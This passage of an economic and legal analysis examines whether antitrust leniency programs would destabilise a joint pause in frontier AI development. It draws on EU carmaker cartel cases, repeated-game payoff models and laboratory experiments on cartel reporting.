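**Vehicle recycling.** EU law requires carmakers to pay for the disposal of old cars where necessary and to tell buyers how recyclable new ones are. Sixteen manufacturers agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle cars and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, according to Eurometal's *EU, UK fine carmakers for recycling cartel*. Volkswagen received the largest fine, more than €127 million.

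The Commission fined the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), which does not make cars, as the cartel's facilitator because it had organized many of the meetings and contacts, EUbusiness reported. An auditor or industry body that ran a joint pause would face the same risk in Europe. It could also apply for leniency, as in the United States.

On the same day, the CMA announced fines of £77.7 million for similar conduct in Britain. Mercedes-Benz had also reported the conduct there and received immunity, according to Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel*.

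### The car emissions case

The emissions case is the closest of the three to a joint pause because the companies agreed on how far to develop a technology, and the Commission did not find that they had fixed prices or divided customers.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

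The companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of average consumption. According to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, all of them had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. By settling tank sizes and refill ranges together, each company learned that its rivals would not compete to exceed the legal standard.

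The Commission found an infringement "by object", so it did not have to prove any effect on the market. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the companies could be liable even if they never carried out the agreement. BMW said that it had consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes, and that the Commission had acknowledged this, but it was fined anyway. A lab that signed a pause agreement with its rivals and secretly kept training would probably still be liable for having made the agreement.

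The Commission had never before treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel, so it reduced every fine by 20 percent. Daimler had reported the conduct before this precedent existed, which weakens the claim that labs would never confess to an offense that no authority had yet punished. But Daimler may have expected a more conventional case. Daily Sabah's *German carmakers colluded on diesel emissions* (2017) relayed a *Der Spiegel* report that the carmakers had been secretly working together on a range of issues since the 1990s.

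Volkswagen also went to the authorities, but Daimler reached the European Commission first. Volkswagen received a 45 percent reduction in its fine and still paid €502 million, according to Euronews (2021).

BMW never applied for leniency because it considered the allegations exaggerated. Its spokesman, Rebstock, said in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the Commission dropped most of the allegations after reading the company's defense. BMW had set aside about €1.4 billion for a possible fine and paid €373 million. A lab that thought its pause was lawful might reasonably also decide not to apply.

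**Lawful cooperation between the carmakers.** The Commission's competition department also sent the companies a letter about the parts of their cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), these included a standard filler neck for AdBlue, joint development of a software platform, and minimum quality requirements that each company could exceed. The companies could also agree on a common position on future legislation, as long as they did not use those discussions to coordinate their conduct in the market.

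On this reasoning, AI labs could probably share testing tools, set minimum safety standards and lobby together for a law that slows development. A promise not to build a model above a certain capability is harder to defend, because it stops each lab from offering something better. The labs could answer that the limit applies only to models that fail a safety test. That would make it both a minimum standard for safety and a maximum for capability, a combination the letter does not address.

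In 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced fines of 42.3 billion won, about $33 million, for collusion by the same carmakers. Lee describes the Korean commission's objection to a 2006 agreement to use software that reduced the amount of urea a car injected, in *Fair Trade Commission imposes 40 billion KRW fine on Mercedes-Benz, BMW*. BMW had said that the European Commission dropped a similar allegation about dosing software, so a decision by the European Commission to drop an allegation does not reliably predict what the Korean commission will decide.

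The Korean regulator's fines included 20.7 billion won for Mercedes-Benz. The company said it would not have to pay because it had cooperated and had been a leniency applicant in the European case. Rappler (2023) reported that the regulator declined to comment.

Turkey's competition authority found that several of the carmakers' agreements were unlawful, including the one on diesel exhaust, but it imposed no fines because the agreements had no sufficiently direct and significant effect in Turkey. Brazil's authority, CADE, opened a case in 2024 against six companies and 23 individuals, using evidence from a leniency agreement signed that year. In May 2026 its investigators recommended convicting Audi, BMW, Porsche and Volkswagen and dismissing the case against Mercedes-Benz, according to CADE. The contacts took place abroad, but the investigators noted that cars sold or made in Brazil used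 the technology. A pause agreed in California would similarly affect users in Brazil.

### Where the comparison fails

In each of the three cases, the Commission could condemn the unlawful terms and leave the useful cooperation alone. The detergent makers could have reduced their packaging without fixing prices, and the carmakers could have developed a common filler neck without agreeing on tank sizes. A joint pause cannot be divided this way, because the restriction is the safety measure. A pause is therefore more exposed to condemnation than the carmakers' technical work, but the labs would have a better claim to an exemption.

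The carmakers limited a technology that would have made the air cleaner, whereas AI labs would be limiting one they believe could cause a catastrophe. The Commission might not accept that distinction. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's top antitrust enforcer thinks competition between AI companies makes AI safer, while the labs describe it as a danger. An American official quoted alongside her wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

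Secrecy is another difference, though it is less clear in the emissions case. The detergent makers concealed their price agreement, and the recycling cartel worked by keeping information from car buyers. BMW insisted that the AdBlue talks were "clearly not held in secret", because the carmakers had told the oil industry and trade associations about their aims. The Commission nevertheless applied its leniency program and now cites the case as an example of conduct the program covers. A joint pause would not be a public agreement if the labs announced its purpose but kept its important terms to themselves.

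Henkel also had much less to lose by reporting than an AI lab would. Its cartel had ended three years earlier, so it gave up no continuing benefit in exchange for immunity. A lab that reported an active pause to the Commission would have to leave the agreement at once and would give up whatever safety it believed the pause provided.

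## How leniency changes the choice between keeping a pause and reporting it

A lab deciding whether to report an active joint pause must therefore weigh immunity against the pause's remaining benefits. Economists study this kind of choice with a repeated game, in which the same players interact over many periods and can respond to a betrayal by refusing to cooperate later. Two premises of the argument about instability concern such a game: immunity is worth more to a lab than the pause, and each lab expects its rivals to reason the same way. We assume for now that leniency is available to whichever lab reports first.

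### Keeping the pause or resuming

Suppose two labs have agreed to pause, and a period is roughly a year. A lab that keeps the pause earns π in each period. If it secretly resumes while the other lab stays paused, it earns D for one period, which is more than π because it gains ground on its rival. The rival then finds out and the pause collapses. From then on both labs race, and each earns N per period, which is less than π.

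The lab weights next period's earnings by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient lab. In each period of the pause, an authority or court punishes the lab with probability p, and the penalty is F, so the expected penalty per period is pF. A lab that gets leniency instead bears a cost of R, which includes the damages it still owes its customers. For simplicity, we assume that punishment does not itself end the pause.

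Without leniency, the pause holds if

(π − pF)/(1 − δ) ≥ D − pF + δN/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning π and risking the penalty in every period. Dividing by 1 − δ adds up an endless stream of payments, each worth δ times the one before. The right side is the value of resuming, which brings D once and N in every later period. The right side still includes pF because resuming does not undo the offense of agreeing to pause.

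With leniency, a lab that resumes can also report the pause in the same period. R then replaces pF on the right side, and the left side stays the same. Suppose π is 10, D is 16, N is 5, δ is 0.8, p is 0.1, F is 30 and R is 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause | (10 − 3) / 0.2 | 35 |
| Resume without reporting | 16 − 3 + (0.8 × 5) / 0.2 | 33 |
| Resume and report | 16 − 0 + (0.8 × 5) / 0.2 | 36 |

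Keeping the pause is worth 35 to the lab. Defecting is worth 33 without leniency, so the pause holds, and 36 with leniency, so it fails. Resuming gains the lab 6 in the current period but loses it 8 in the future. Immunity adds 3 to the immediate gain, bringing it to 9, just above the future loss. Most of that gain still comes from resuming. A lab that reported the pause but did not resume until the next period would get only 30, so it would rather keep the pause.

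The result depends on values chosen to be close to the point where leniency changes the outcome. With the other values unchanged, leniency makes a difference only if the chance of punishment is between about 9.3 and 11.7 percent per period. Below that range the labs keep the pause with or without leniency, and above it they abandon the pause either way. The cost of reporting, R, matters even more. If R is 1 or higher, the pause holds again, and if R is above 3, a lab that resumes has no reason to report. Under American law, a leniency recipient still owes actual damages, so an R of zero is optimistic for a lab whose customers can prove a loss.

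Assuming that the pause continues after punishment raises the value of keeping it. If a conviction ended the pause, keeping it would be worth only about 32, and a lab would resume even without leniency.

Concern about safety, by contrast, favors keeping the pause. Suppose a lab values the harm that the pause averts at 1 per period, a tenth of what it earns while paused. Keeping the pause is then worth 40, while resuming and reporting is still worth 36, so the lab keeps the pause. The payoffs in an ordinary cartel include no such term, because its members gain only profit from restraint.

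### Two opposite effects of cheaper confession

The formula includes leniency only as a benefit to a lab that breaks the pause. Leniency can also benefit the labs that keep the pause, by reducing their penalties when the authorities investigate. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, built an early model of this problem. Their competition authority divides a fixed budget between opening investigations and winning cases. The members of a cartel decide in advance whether to all stay silent or all confess if an investigation begins.

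Reduced fines lower the expected cost of joining a cartel, so some cartels form that full fines would have prevented. But reduced fines also lead members to confess once an investigation is open, which makes convictions certain and frees staff for other cases. Motta and Polo find that the benefit outweighs the harm when the authority lacks the resources to deter cartels outright. An authority with a large enough budget would do better without leniency. Leniency has no effect when the budget is very small, because members don't believe prosecutors could win without a confession.

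Their cartels confess only as a group. That follows from their assumption that a firm which breaks with the cartel can no longer be fined for its past conduct, so such a firm has no use for immunity. Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, studied what leniency does to trust within a cartel and identified three ways in which it can break one up:

- It protects a defector from fines. In the worked example, this is the 3 that immunity adds to the gain from resuming.
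- It protects a defector from the other members' retaliation. A cartel can threaten a cheater with a very harsh price war if it also promises to restore cooperation afterwards. Reporting makes that promise less valuable, so the other members cannot credibly threaten as harsh a war. This effect requires repeat offenders to face higher expected penalties.
- It makes joining or staying in a cartel riskier, because a member who misjudges the others may end up as the one who pays.

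Spagnolo also showed that an authority could deter cartels completely by giving the fines paid by the other members to the first member that reports the cartel. In the example where the pause averts harm worth 1 per period, a reward of more than 4 would make the pause fail again. That threshold is less than a seventh of the other lab's penalty. American law offers such rewards to employees but not to companies.

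*Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2008) combines these forces in one model. Each period, the cartel's members learn how likely the authority is to convict them without a confession. If the likelihood is high enough, they stop colluding and all apply for leniency. Otherwise they keep colluding. Only the first applicant gets leniency, and which member is first is random.

Harrington names three effects of leniency on collusion. The Deviator Amnesty Effect makes collusion harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can report at the same time and receive leniency. The Cartel Amnesty Effect makes collusion easier to sustain because members know they may be able to reduce their penalties by seeking leniency later if things go badly. The Race to the Courthouse Effect also makes collusion harder to sustain. More generous terms can lead all the members to confess when they would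 otherwise have stayed silent, and all but one of them then pay the full penalty.

Through the Cartel Amnesty Effect, leniency can sustain a pause that would otherwise fail. Suppose now that a conviction ends the pause, and that a warning, such as a raid, always comes in time for the labs to report before prosecutors have a case. Without leniency, keeping the pause is worth about 32 and resuming is worth 33, so the pause fails. With leniency, both labs race to report after the warning, and each has an even chance of escaping a penalty of 30. This lowers the average penalty from a successful investigation from 30 to 15 and raises the value of keeping the pause to 37.5. The pause now holds, because resuming and reporting immediately is worth only 36.

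This depends on a well-timed warning and a small group. With four labs, each has only a one in four chance of immunity, so the average penalty is 22.5 and the pause is worth about 35, which is too little. Harrington finds that the Deviator Amnesty Effect generally outweighs the Cartel Amnesty Effect when leniency is generous, because a lone defector can count on immunity now, while a loyal member has only a chance of it later. He constructed a case in which waiving only 43 percent of the fine worked better than waiving all of it, but he considered its assumptions extreme, and the frequency of collusion barely differed. In 27 variations with more natural assumptions, full leniency for the first firm was always best.

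The threat of a leniency report could also help sustain a pause. A lab that quietly resumes gains 6 in the current period. If the other lab would respond by reporting the pause, the lab that resumed would face a certain penalty of 30 instead of a 10 percent chance of one, and resuming would no longer be worthwhile. But a lab planning to resume can report first, so the threat would mainly restrain a lab that could not get leniency itself, such as one that clearly originated the pause.

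Spagnolo's survey of the theory, *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, finds that threats to report a cheater suit auctions, where a cheating bidder either takes the contract or doesn't. In an ordinary market, a firm can cheat so slightly that the others would lose more by reporting it than by tolerating it. A lab could do the same by restarting one small training run. *Strategic leniency* (2020) lists punishing a cheating member and making a planned exit from a cartel among the ways firms might exploit leniency.

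### The race to report

So far the lab has assumed that its rival will keep the pause. Now suppose that neither lab has resumed, but each has to decide whether to report before the other does. Let V be the value of a continuing pause and W the value of the labs' position after the pause collapses.

If both labs stay silent, each gets V − pF, while a lab that reports alone gets W − R. Mutual silence is therefore stable when V − W ≥ pF − R, that is, when the pause is worth at least as much as the protection a lab would gain by reporting. In the original example, V is 35 and W is 25, so the pause is worth 10. The protection is worth only 3, so a lab that is sure its rival will stay silent also stays silent.

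A lab that is unsure has to consider all four outcomes. If both labs report, each is assumed to have an even chance of being first.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stays silent | 32 | −5 |
| Lab reports | 25 | 10 |

Silence is better by 7 if the rival also stays silent, and reporting is better by 15 if the rival reports. A lab that puts the chance of a rival's report at q should report when 15q is greater than 7(1 − q), which is when q is above 7/22, or about 32 percent. A lab can therefore have reason to report even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

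The probability of each rival reporting that would justify a lab's own report is lower in a larger group. With three rivals who decide independently, a lab should report if it thinks each one is more than about 12 percent likely to report.

Mutual silence and mutual reporting are both stable here, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen. One way to choose between them is risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game between two players, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better when the other player is equally likely to do either thing. A lab does better by reporting when the other lab has a 50 percent chance of reporting, so reporting is risk-dominant even though both labs would prefer mutual silence. Spagnolo used this idea to measure how risky a cartel becomes under leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*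 (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) supports using risk dominance, because the risk-dominant outcome prevails in its model when firms have incomplete information.

If the chance of punishment in the current period rose above one-third, the protection would be worth more than the pause. Each lab would then report regardless of what it expected the other to do. Harrington calls this change the Race to the Courthouse Effect, and it turns a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

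### Reporting before prosecutors have a case

In practice, one company usually reports alone, and nothing suggests that its partners expected it. Harrington's 2013 paper *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* explains this with a model in which each of two firms has private evidence about how strong the authority's case is. For instance, a firm might have heard from a suspicious customer or know what investigators took from its offices.

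A firm then has two reasons to apply for leniency. It may fear that the authority will convict it, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect, or that the other firm will apply first, which he calls the pre-emption effect. The pre-emption effect can lead a firm to apply even when its own evidence suggests that prosecutors have almost nothing. If leniency is very generous, a firm would stay silent only if its evidence were extremely reassuring. Even a firm with such evidence knows that the other firm probably lacks it and will therefore probably apply, so it applies too. In Harrington's 2013 model, both firms then apply regardless of their evidence.

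The two effects reinforce each other. If prosecutors become more aggressive, each firm worries more about conviction, then about the other firm's worry, and so on. But the effect of private information depends on how generous leniency is. In one of Harrington's examples, conviction is more likely with private information than with shared information only if leniency waives more than about 28 percent of the fine.

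The 2013 model starts after the cartel has broken up, when V − W is zero and the firms have only penalties to consider. Labs in an active pause still have something to lose by reporting, so the prediction that everyone reports doesn't carry over directly. It would apply more closely to labs whose pause had already ended.

Gärtner (2013), in *Corporate Leniency in a Dynamic World*, gets a similar result without private information. In his model, two firms both see the risk of detection rise and fall over time. If the risk gets high enough, each will report no matter what the other does. Just below that level, each firm fears that the risk will rise and the other will report, so it reports now. Each firm can foresee this too, so both report at an even lower level of risk. If the risk moves smoothly and firms can act at any moment, even a small possibility of serious danger later makes both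 report immediately.

A pause would slow this process, because a lab that waits keeps the benefits of the pause for another period. Sudden changes in risk would also weaken it. A lab that expects no news for months and then perhaps a raid has less to gain by reporting a day early than one that watches the risk climb each week. However, under the American program a few hours can decide who gets leniency, which is close to the conditions under which Gärtner finds the strongest effect.

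Gärtner concludes that treating latecomers harshly may matter more than the size of the discount for the first firm. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, also find it useful to restrict leniency to the first informant. In the example, if a lab that loses the race can still get half off its penalty, as the second applicant can in Europe, its penalty falls from 30 to 15 and the threshold for reporting rises from 32 to 48 percent.

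### When immunity would be worth more than the pause

Four features of AI development could change the value of a pause: a catastrophe that would harm every lab, a large prize for the leader, imperfect verification, and competition from labs outside the agreement. The table applies them to the original example one at a time, with the full penalty set at 30 and R at zero.

| Change to the example | Keep the pause | Resume quietly | Resume and report | Does the pause hold? |
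|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 33 | 36 | Only without leniency |
| After a collapse, a 5% chance each period of a disaster that ends all profits | 35 | 29.7 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Resuming wins a lasting lead worth 1 per period | 35 | 37 | 40 | No |
| The rival takes two periods to notice | 35 | 39.4 | 41.8 | No |
| Verification cuts D to 14 | 35 | 31 | 34 | Yes |
| Verification cuts D to 14 but raises p to 12% | 32 | 30.4 | 34 | Only without leniency |
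| Outside labs cost a paused lab 1 per period | 30 | 33 | 36 | No |

A shared catastrophe that would destroy the lab's own business gives even a lab that cares only about profit a reason not to resume. In the example, a 1.3 percent risk of catastrophe in each period after the pause collapses is enough to make the pause hold with leniency in place.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a much fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

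The firms in that model make no agreement. They slow down out of self-interest if the danger is high enough, and labs that did the same would have no conspiracy to report. An agreement helps most when the danger is in the middle range, where labs could either race or slow down and need a way to coordinate on slowing down. A lab also has the most reason to worry about being reported in that range, because the pause already depends on trust.

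Work on rivalry between countries reaches a similar conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so each country's best outcome is for nobody to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium. Both conclusions depend on the players believing in the danger. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round. Two players who are always safe earn 59 in total, and two who are never safe earn 68 before any losses. Safety becomes the better joint choice only if unsafe play carries more than about a 13 percent risk of losing everything. An executive who puts that risk at 2 percent would see no dilemma, because unsafe play would seem better both individually and jointly.

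If a short head start leads to a lasting advantage, a lab has much more to gain by resuming. In the example, a lead worth just 1 per period breaks the pause even without leniency. But this advantage gives a lab little reason to report, because a lab that only reports releases its rivals from the pause at the same moment as itself and gets no head start.

One exception comes from Ellis and Wilson's model, described in Spagnolo's survey, in which a firm may report to damage its competitors, since fines and the imprisonment of their managers would weaken them in later competition. A lab that expected a close race might value several months of legal trouble at a rival almost as much as a head start. In the same model, the fear of being reported can stabilize a cartel that does form, because any defection will bring a report and its penalties.

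If verification is so weak that a rival takes two periods to notice that a lab has resumed, the lab gets D twice and the pause fails with or without leniency. The lab's best plan is to resume secretly and report just before the rival finds out, because reporting at once would end the pause and give up the second period of hidden progress.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden work makes restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a firm waits to reveal a capability it has developed, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Verification addresses this by reducing D, but it also leaves a record of the agreement, as Felstead warns. In the table, evaluators save the pause by cutting D from 16 to 14. If their records also raise the chance of punishment to 12 percent, the pause fails again, but only because of leniency.

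The problem may get worse with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. As it grows, each country could make a secret advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring an advance therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation can last almost 19 months. Matched safety research on both sides would extend it to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. Doubling that cost would rule out cooperation from the start.

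Gan's countries face no antitrust law, but for labs that do, leniency would make a pause end sooner. In the worked example, the labs can keep a pause without leniency until the payoff from resuming, D, exceeds 18. With leniency, they can keep it only until D exceeds 15. If D starts low and rises steadily, the pause will fail either way, but it will fail sooner with leniency.

Labs outside the agreement reduce π, because a paused lab loses customers and researchers to competitors that are still improving their models. They also reduce the pause's safety benefit. Anthropic warned in its June essay, as quoted by Felstead, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up". Axios reported a similar fear in Washington about Chinese models with openly available weights.

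Outsiders might still need some time to catch up with the paused labs. Gan assumes a follower six months behind that gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the example, the pause holds as long as π, its value per period to the labs inside it, is at least 9.6 without leniency or 10.2 with leniency. A determined outsider could reduce π by much more than that difference of 0.6.

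### What labs expect of their rivals

A lab that doubts its rivals enough can report the pause even if it values the pause far more than immunity. The next table shows how much doubt that would take, again changing one factor at a time.

| Change to the example | A lab reports if it puts the chance of a rival's report above |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The pause averts harm worth 1 per period | 44% |
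| After a collapse, a 5% chance each period of a disaster that ends all profits | 43% |
| The lab that loses the race can still get half off | 48% |
| The first lab to report still pays 10 | 63% |
| The chance of punishment jumps to 20% for one period | 21% |

Concern about catastrophe affects this choice less than the choice between keeping the pause and resuming, because a rival's report would end the pause whatever the lab did. A 5 percent risk of disaster is more than enough to stop a lab that trusts its rival from resuming, but it raises the threshold for reporting only from 32 to 43 percent. The penalty that a leniency recipient still owes matters more. If it were a third of the full penalty, silence would become the risk-dominant choice.

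Rivals' beliefs about the danger also matter. A lab that fears a catastrophe may know that another lab's chief executive doesn't, and it would then expect that lab to resume or report as soon as doing so was to its advantage. Public statements can help a little, but a lab can make them without believing them. Evaluators could reassure a lab about its rival's training runs, but not about whether the rival's lawyers had asked the Antitrust Division for a marker.

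Labs would have some reasons to expect their partners not to report them. A lab whose only rival was ineligible for leniency would not have to fear a race to report. The labs would also expect to deal with one another for years, and a reputation for reporting partners would make later cooperation on safety harder. But a lab has to consider every rival, and private trouble at any one of them, such as a customer complaint or a nervous executive, could start the race.

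A fixed end date makes these expectations worse. During the last period of a pause, a lab has no future cooperation to lose, so V − W is close to zero and silence is stable only if reporting costs at least as much as the expected penalty. Labs that foresee a race at the end have reason to report in the period before, and by the same reasoning in the one before that. Gärtner describes an earlier model by Evgenia Motchenkova in which a fine that grows on a known schedule has the same effect, and firms report at the beginning. A pause that lasts until models pass a safety test is less exposed to this problem, because nobody knows which period will be the last.

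Even after a pause ends on good terms, its members can face charges or lawsuits for having agreed to it, but they no longer have a pause to protect. This is the situation in Harrington's 2013 paper. As long as any of them could get leniency somewhere, each would have to keep trusting the others not to report it, even after they had all returned to competing.

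## What experiments and cartel records show about leniency

In the worked example, a lab should report the pause if it thinks its rival is more than 32 percent likely to report. The model does not show what a real lab would estimate, or how readily people betray one another when they gain from it. Evidence on both comes from laboratory experiments in which students play firms, and from the records of competition authorities.

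Official records include only the cartels that were discovered. If prosecutors uncover 10 cartels annually before a leniency program begins and 20 annually afterward, the program may be exposing cartels that would have stayed hidden. But companies may also be forming more cartels, perhaps because leniency has made collusion less risky. Experimenters avoid this problem because they see every agreement, including those that escape punishment, and can run the same game with and without leniency.

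### The price-fixing games

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), in *Blowing the Whistle*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Participants played in groups of three and set prices only once. Group members could talk beforehand for up to ten minutes, but if they did, they risked a fine of 10 percent of their revenue. In one version of the game, members who reported their own cartel paid a smaller fine. In another, they received a share of the fines the others paid.

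To see how long price agreements last, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, kept 156 students in Amsterdam in the same groups of three for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. Some groups could not discuss prices, and some could do so without penalty. In other groups, members who discussed prices had a 15 percent chance each round of being fined a tenth of that round's revenue. The remaining groups faced the same risk but could also report the cartel. The first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid all of it.

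Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, paired 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome as rival firms. Each firm earned 100 points per round when the two competed and 180 when both charged the most profitable joint price. A firm that undercut that price could make 296 and leave the other with 20. Pairs that discussed prices faced a 10 percent chance each round of a 200-point fine for each firm.

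Players in these pairs could report secretly, before their partner learned of any price cut, or openly, after both had seen the prices. The secret option makes this the closest of the experiments to a joint pause, since a lab could also resume work and report before its rivals noticed. The table gives the main results.

| | No cartel law | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency plus a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
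| Pairs without a cartel that formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Rounds in which a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Cartels that a member reported in a given round | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price inside cartels (competitive price: 3) | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

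### Fewer agreements

Leniency reduced the number of cartels in all three experiments. In the Amsterdam experiment, groups colluded in 47 percent of rounds when there was no risk of a fine, 27 percent when they risked a fine, and 13 percent when members could also get leniency.

The Amsterdam students were about as willing to collude under leniency as under fines alone. But a cartel needed all three members to agree, and under leniency one member more often blocked the other two. About a tenth of the students in the leniency groups never agreed to discuss prices, while everyone in the other groups did at least once. A pause that needs every leading lab has the same weakness, because one cautious general counsel could stop it.

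Some firms that avoid explicit agreements may still coordinate without talking. *From overt to tacit collusion* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) studied this possibility in a separate experiment. Bigoni and colleagues found that pairs without a cartel charged somewhat more when the law punished cartels (4.2 with fines and 4.1 with leniency) than when it did not (3.5). They suggest that when talking is risky, a partner's refusal to talk no longer signals an unwillingness to cooperate. In a later experiment, however, the same researchers found that pairs who had not talked charged close to the competitive price. Labs afraid to sign an agreement could still lawfully pause in parallel, but these results give little reason to expect them to manage it without talking.

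### Shorter-lived agreements

None of the agreements that did form in Amsterdam with leniency lasted more than one round. Members reported 78 percent of them, and at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent, compared with about 75 percent in the groups without leniency.

The pairs in Stockholm and Rome undercut each other less often with leniency than with no cartel law, which is the only sense in which *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* describes the surviving cartels as more stable. About 70 percent of those who did undercut their partners also secretly reported the cartel, rising to more than 90 percent in the last five rounds. Partly for that reason, a cartel had about a 51 percent chance of ending in a report in any given round, more than five times the rate with fines alone.

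Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because they matched players differently. In Amsterdam the groups never changed, so distrust from an early betrayal may have lasted the whole session. In Stockholm and Rome the researchers periodically shuffled the pairs, and players could use what they had learned from one failed cartel in the next. The frontier labs are few and cannot change rivals, so their position is more like that of the Amsterdam students.

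Pairs were also less likely to collude again after a report than after a conviction the authority had obtained by itself. With fines alone, close to 40 percent of convicted pairs formed a new cartel immediately. Pairs almost never did so after one member had cheated and reported the other, and their prices stayed near the competitive level. Labs whose pause ended in a confession would probably find it hard to negotiate another, even if the law had changed in the meantime.

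### Stricter agreements among those that survive

Surviving cartels charged higher prices when the law punished collusion. The average of 7.0 with leniency somewhat overstates this effect, because a report ended the cartel and the average therefore excluded any price war that followed. In the rounds when a newly matched pair first colluded, the average price was 5.9 with no cartel law, 7.0 with fines and 6.7 with leniency.

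This is partly because the law discouraged people who never meant to keep their word. With no cartel law, 27 percent of players chose a price of 4 or less in the first round of a new cartel, probably planning to cheat from the start. With fines or leniency, only about 16 or 17 percent did. Players also had more to lose under leniency if a cartel broke up. Those who cheated after at least one round of successful collusion went on to earn an average of 119 points a round, compared with 160 under fines alone.

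With fines alone, players punished cheaters by reporting them in 29 percent of the cases where only the partner had cheated, even though they then had to pay the full 200-point fine themselves. When the researchers removed the option to report, average cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Players who knew they would never meet the same partner again reported cheaters even more often, which suggests that many did it out of anger. If the same is true of executives, a lab that resumed in secret could not count on its rivals to keep quiet just because a report would hurt them too.

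In a joint pause, strict restrictions would be the equivalent of a high cartel price. Leniency might deter labs that intend to cheat, leaving a smaller group that trust one another enough to accept strict terms. But the evidence for this effect is mixed. In the Amsterdam experiment, leniency lowered prices overall, and prices within the surviving cartels were, if anything, lower too.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, rewards for reporting broke up almost every cartel. A player who reported alone received the partner's fine, and players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first round. Many had apparently formed the cartel only to collect the reward, which explains why attempts to collude were more common than with leniency alone. Apesteguia and colleagues had also found that rewards did not reduce the number of cartels. Under American law, rewards go to individuals, not companies,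 so neither experiment matches the choice an AI lab would face.

Bigoni and colleagues also tried excluding the ringleader from leniency, as the United States does. Deterrence did not change, but prices rose. They call this result very preliminary because their experiment was not designed to test the question. The result does not support the idea that labs could make a pause much safer by having a lab that is ineligible for leniency propose it.

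### Fear of betrayal without fear of detection

A firm might stay out of a cartel for fear that prosecutors will discover it or that a partner will report it. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) separated these fears by including games in which the authority never discovered a cartel on its own, so players paid a fine only if someone reported. The study used 256 students in Rome and eight versions of the same two-firm game, four of them from the earlier experiment.

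The researchers measure how much trust an agreement requires by β, the lowest probability of the partner's loyalty at which loyalty is worthwhile:

β = (gain from betraying a disloyal partner) / (gain from betraying a disloyal partner + gain from staying loyal to a loyal one)

The 32 percent threshold in the worked example corresponds to a β of about 68 percent. Leniency raises β because a partner who cheats will also report, so the loyal member faces a fine as well as lost sales.

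Leniency reduced attempts to form a cartel by nearly 50 percentage points compared with no cartel law, when the fine was 1,000 points (ten times what a firm earned in a competitive round) and there was no chance of detection. The same fine without leniency reduced attempts by about 26 percentage points less. Part of the deterrence probably came from telling players that cartels were illegal, since the instructions for the game with no cartel law did not mention legality. That would affect both versions with a fine, so it can't explain the difference between them.

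When leniency was available, adding a 2 percent chance of detection reduced attempts by only another 2.9 percentage points, which could have been chance. Without leniency, the same change reduced attempts by 16 points. Lowering the fine to 200 and raising the chance of detection to 10 percent kept the expected fine for an unreported cartel the same, but increased attempts under leniency by 9.3 points. Players who could get leniency worried more about how much a betrayal would cost them than about the authority's own investigations.

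This is the best experimental support for the premise that labs would act on what they expect of one another. A pause could fail even if the Antitrust Division were not looking for it. But in the experiment a report always led to a fine, whereas prosecutors might decide that an openly declared safety pause was not a crime. If a rival's report had a 10 percent chance of leading to a 1,000-point fine, the other player's expected fine would be 100 points, half the smallest fine in the experiment.

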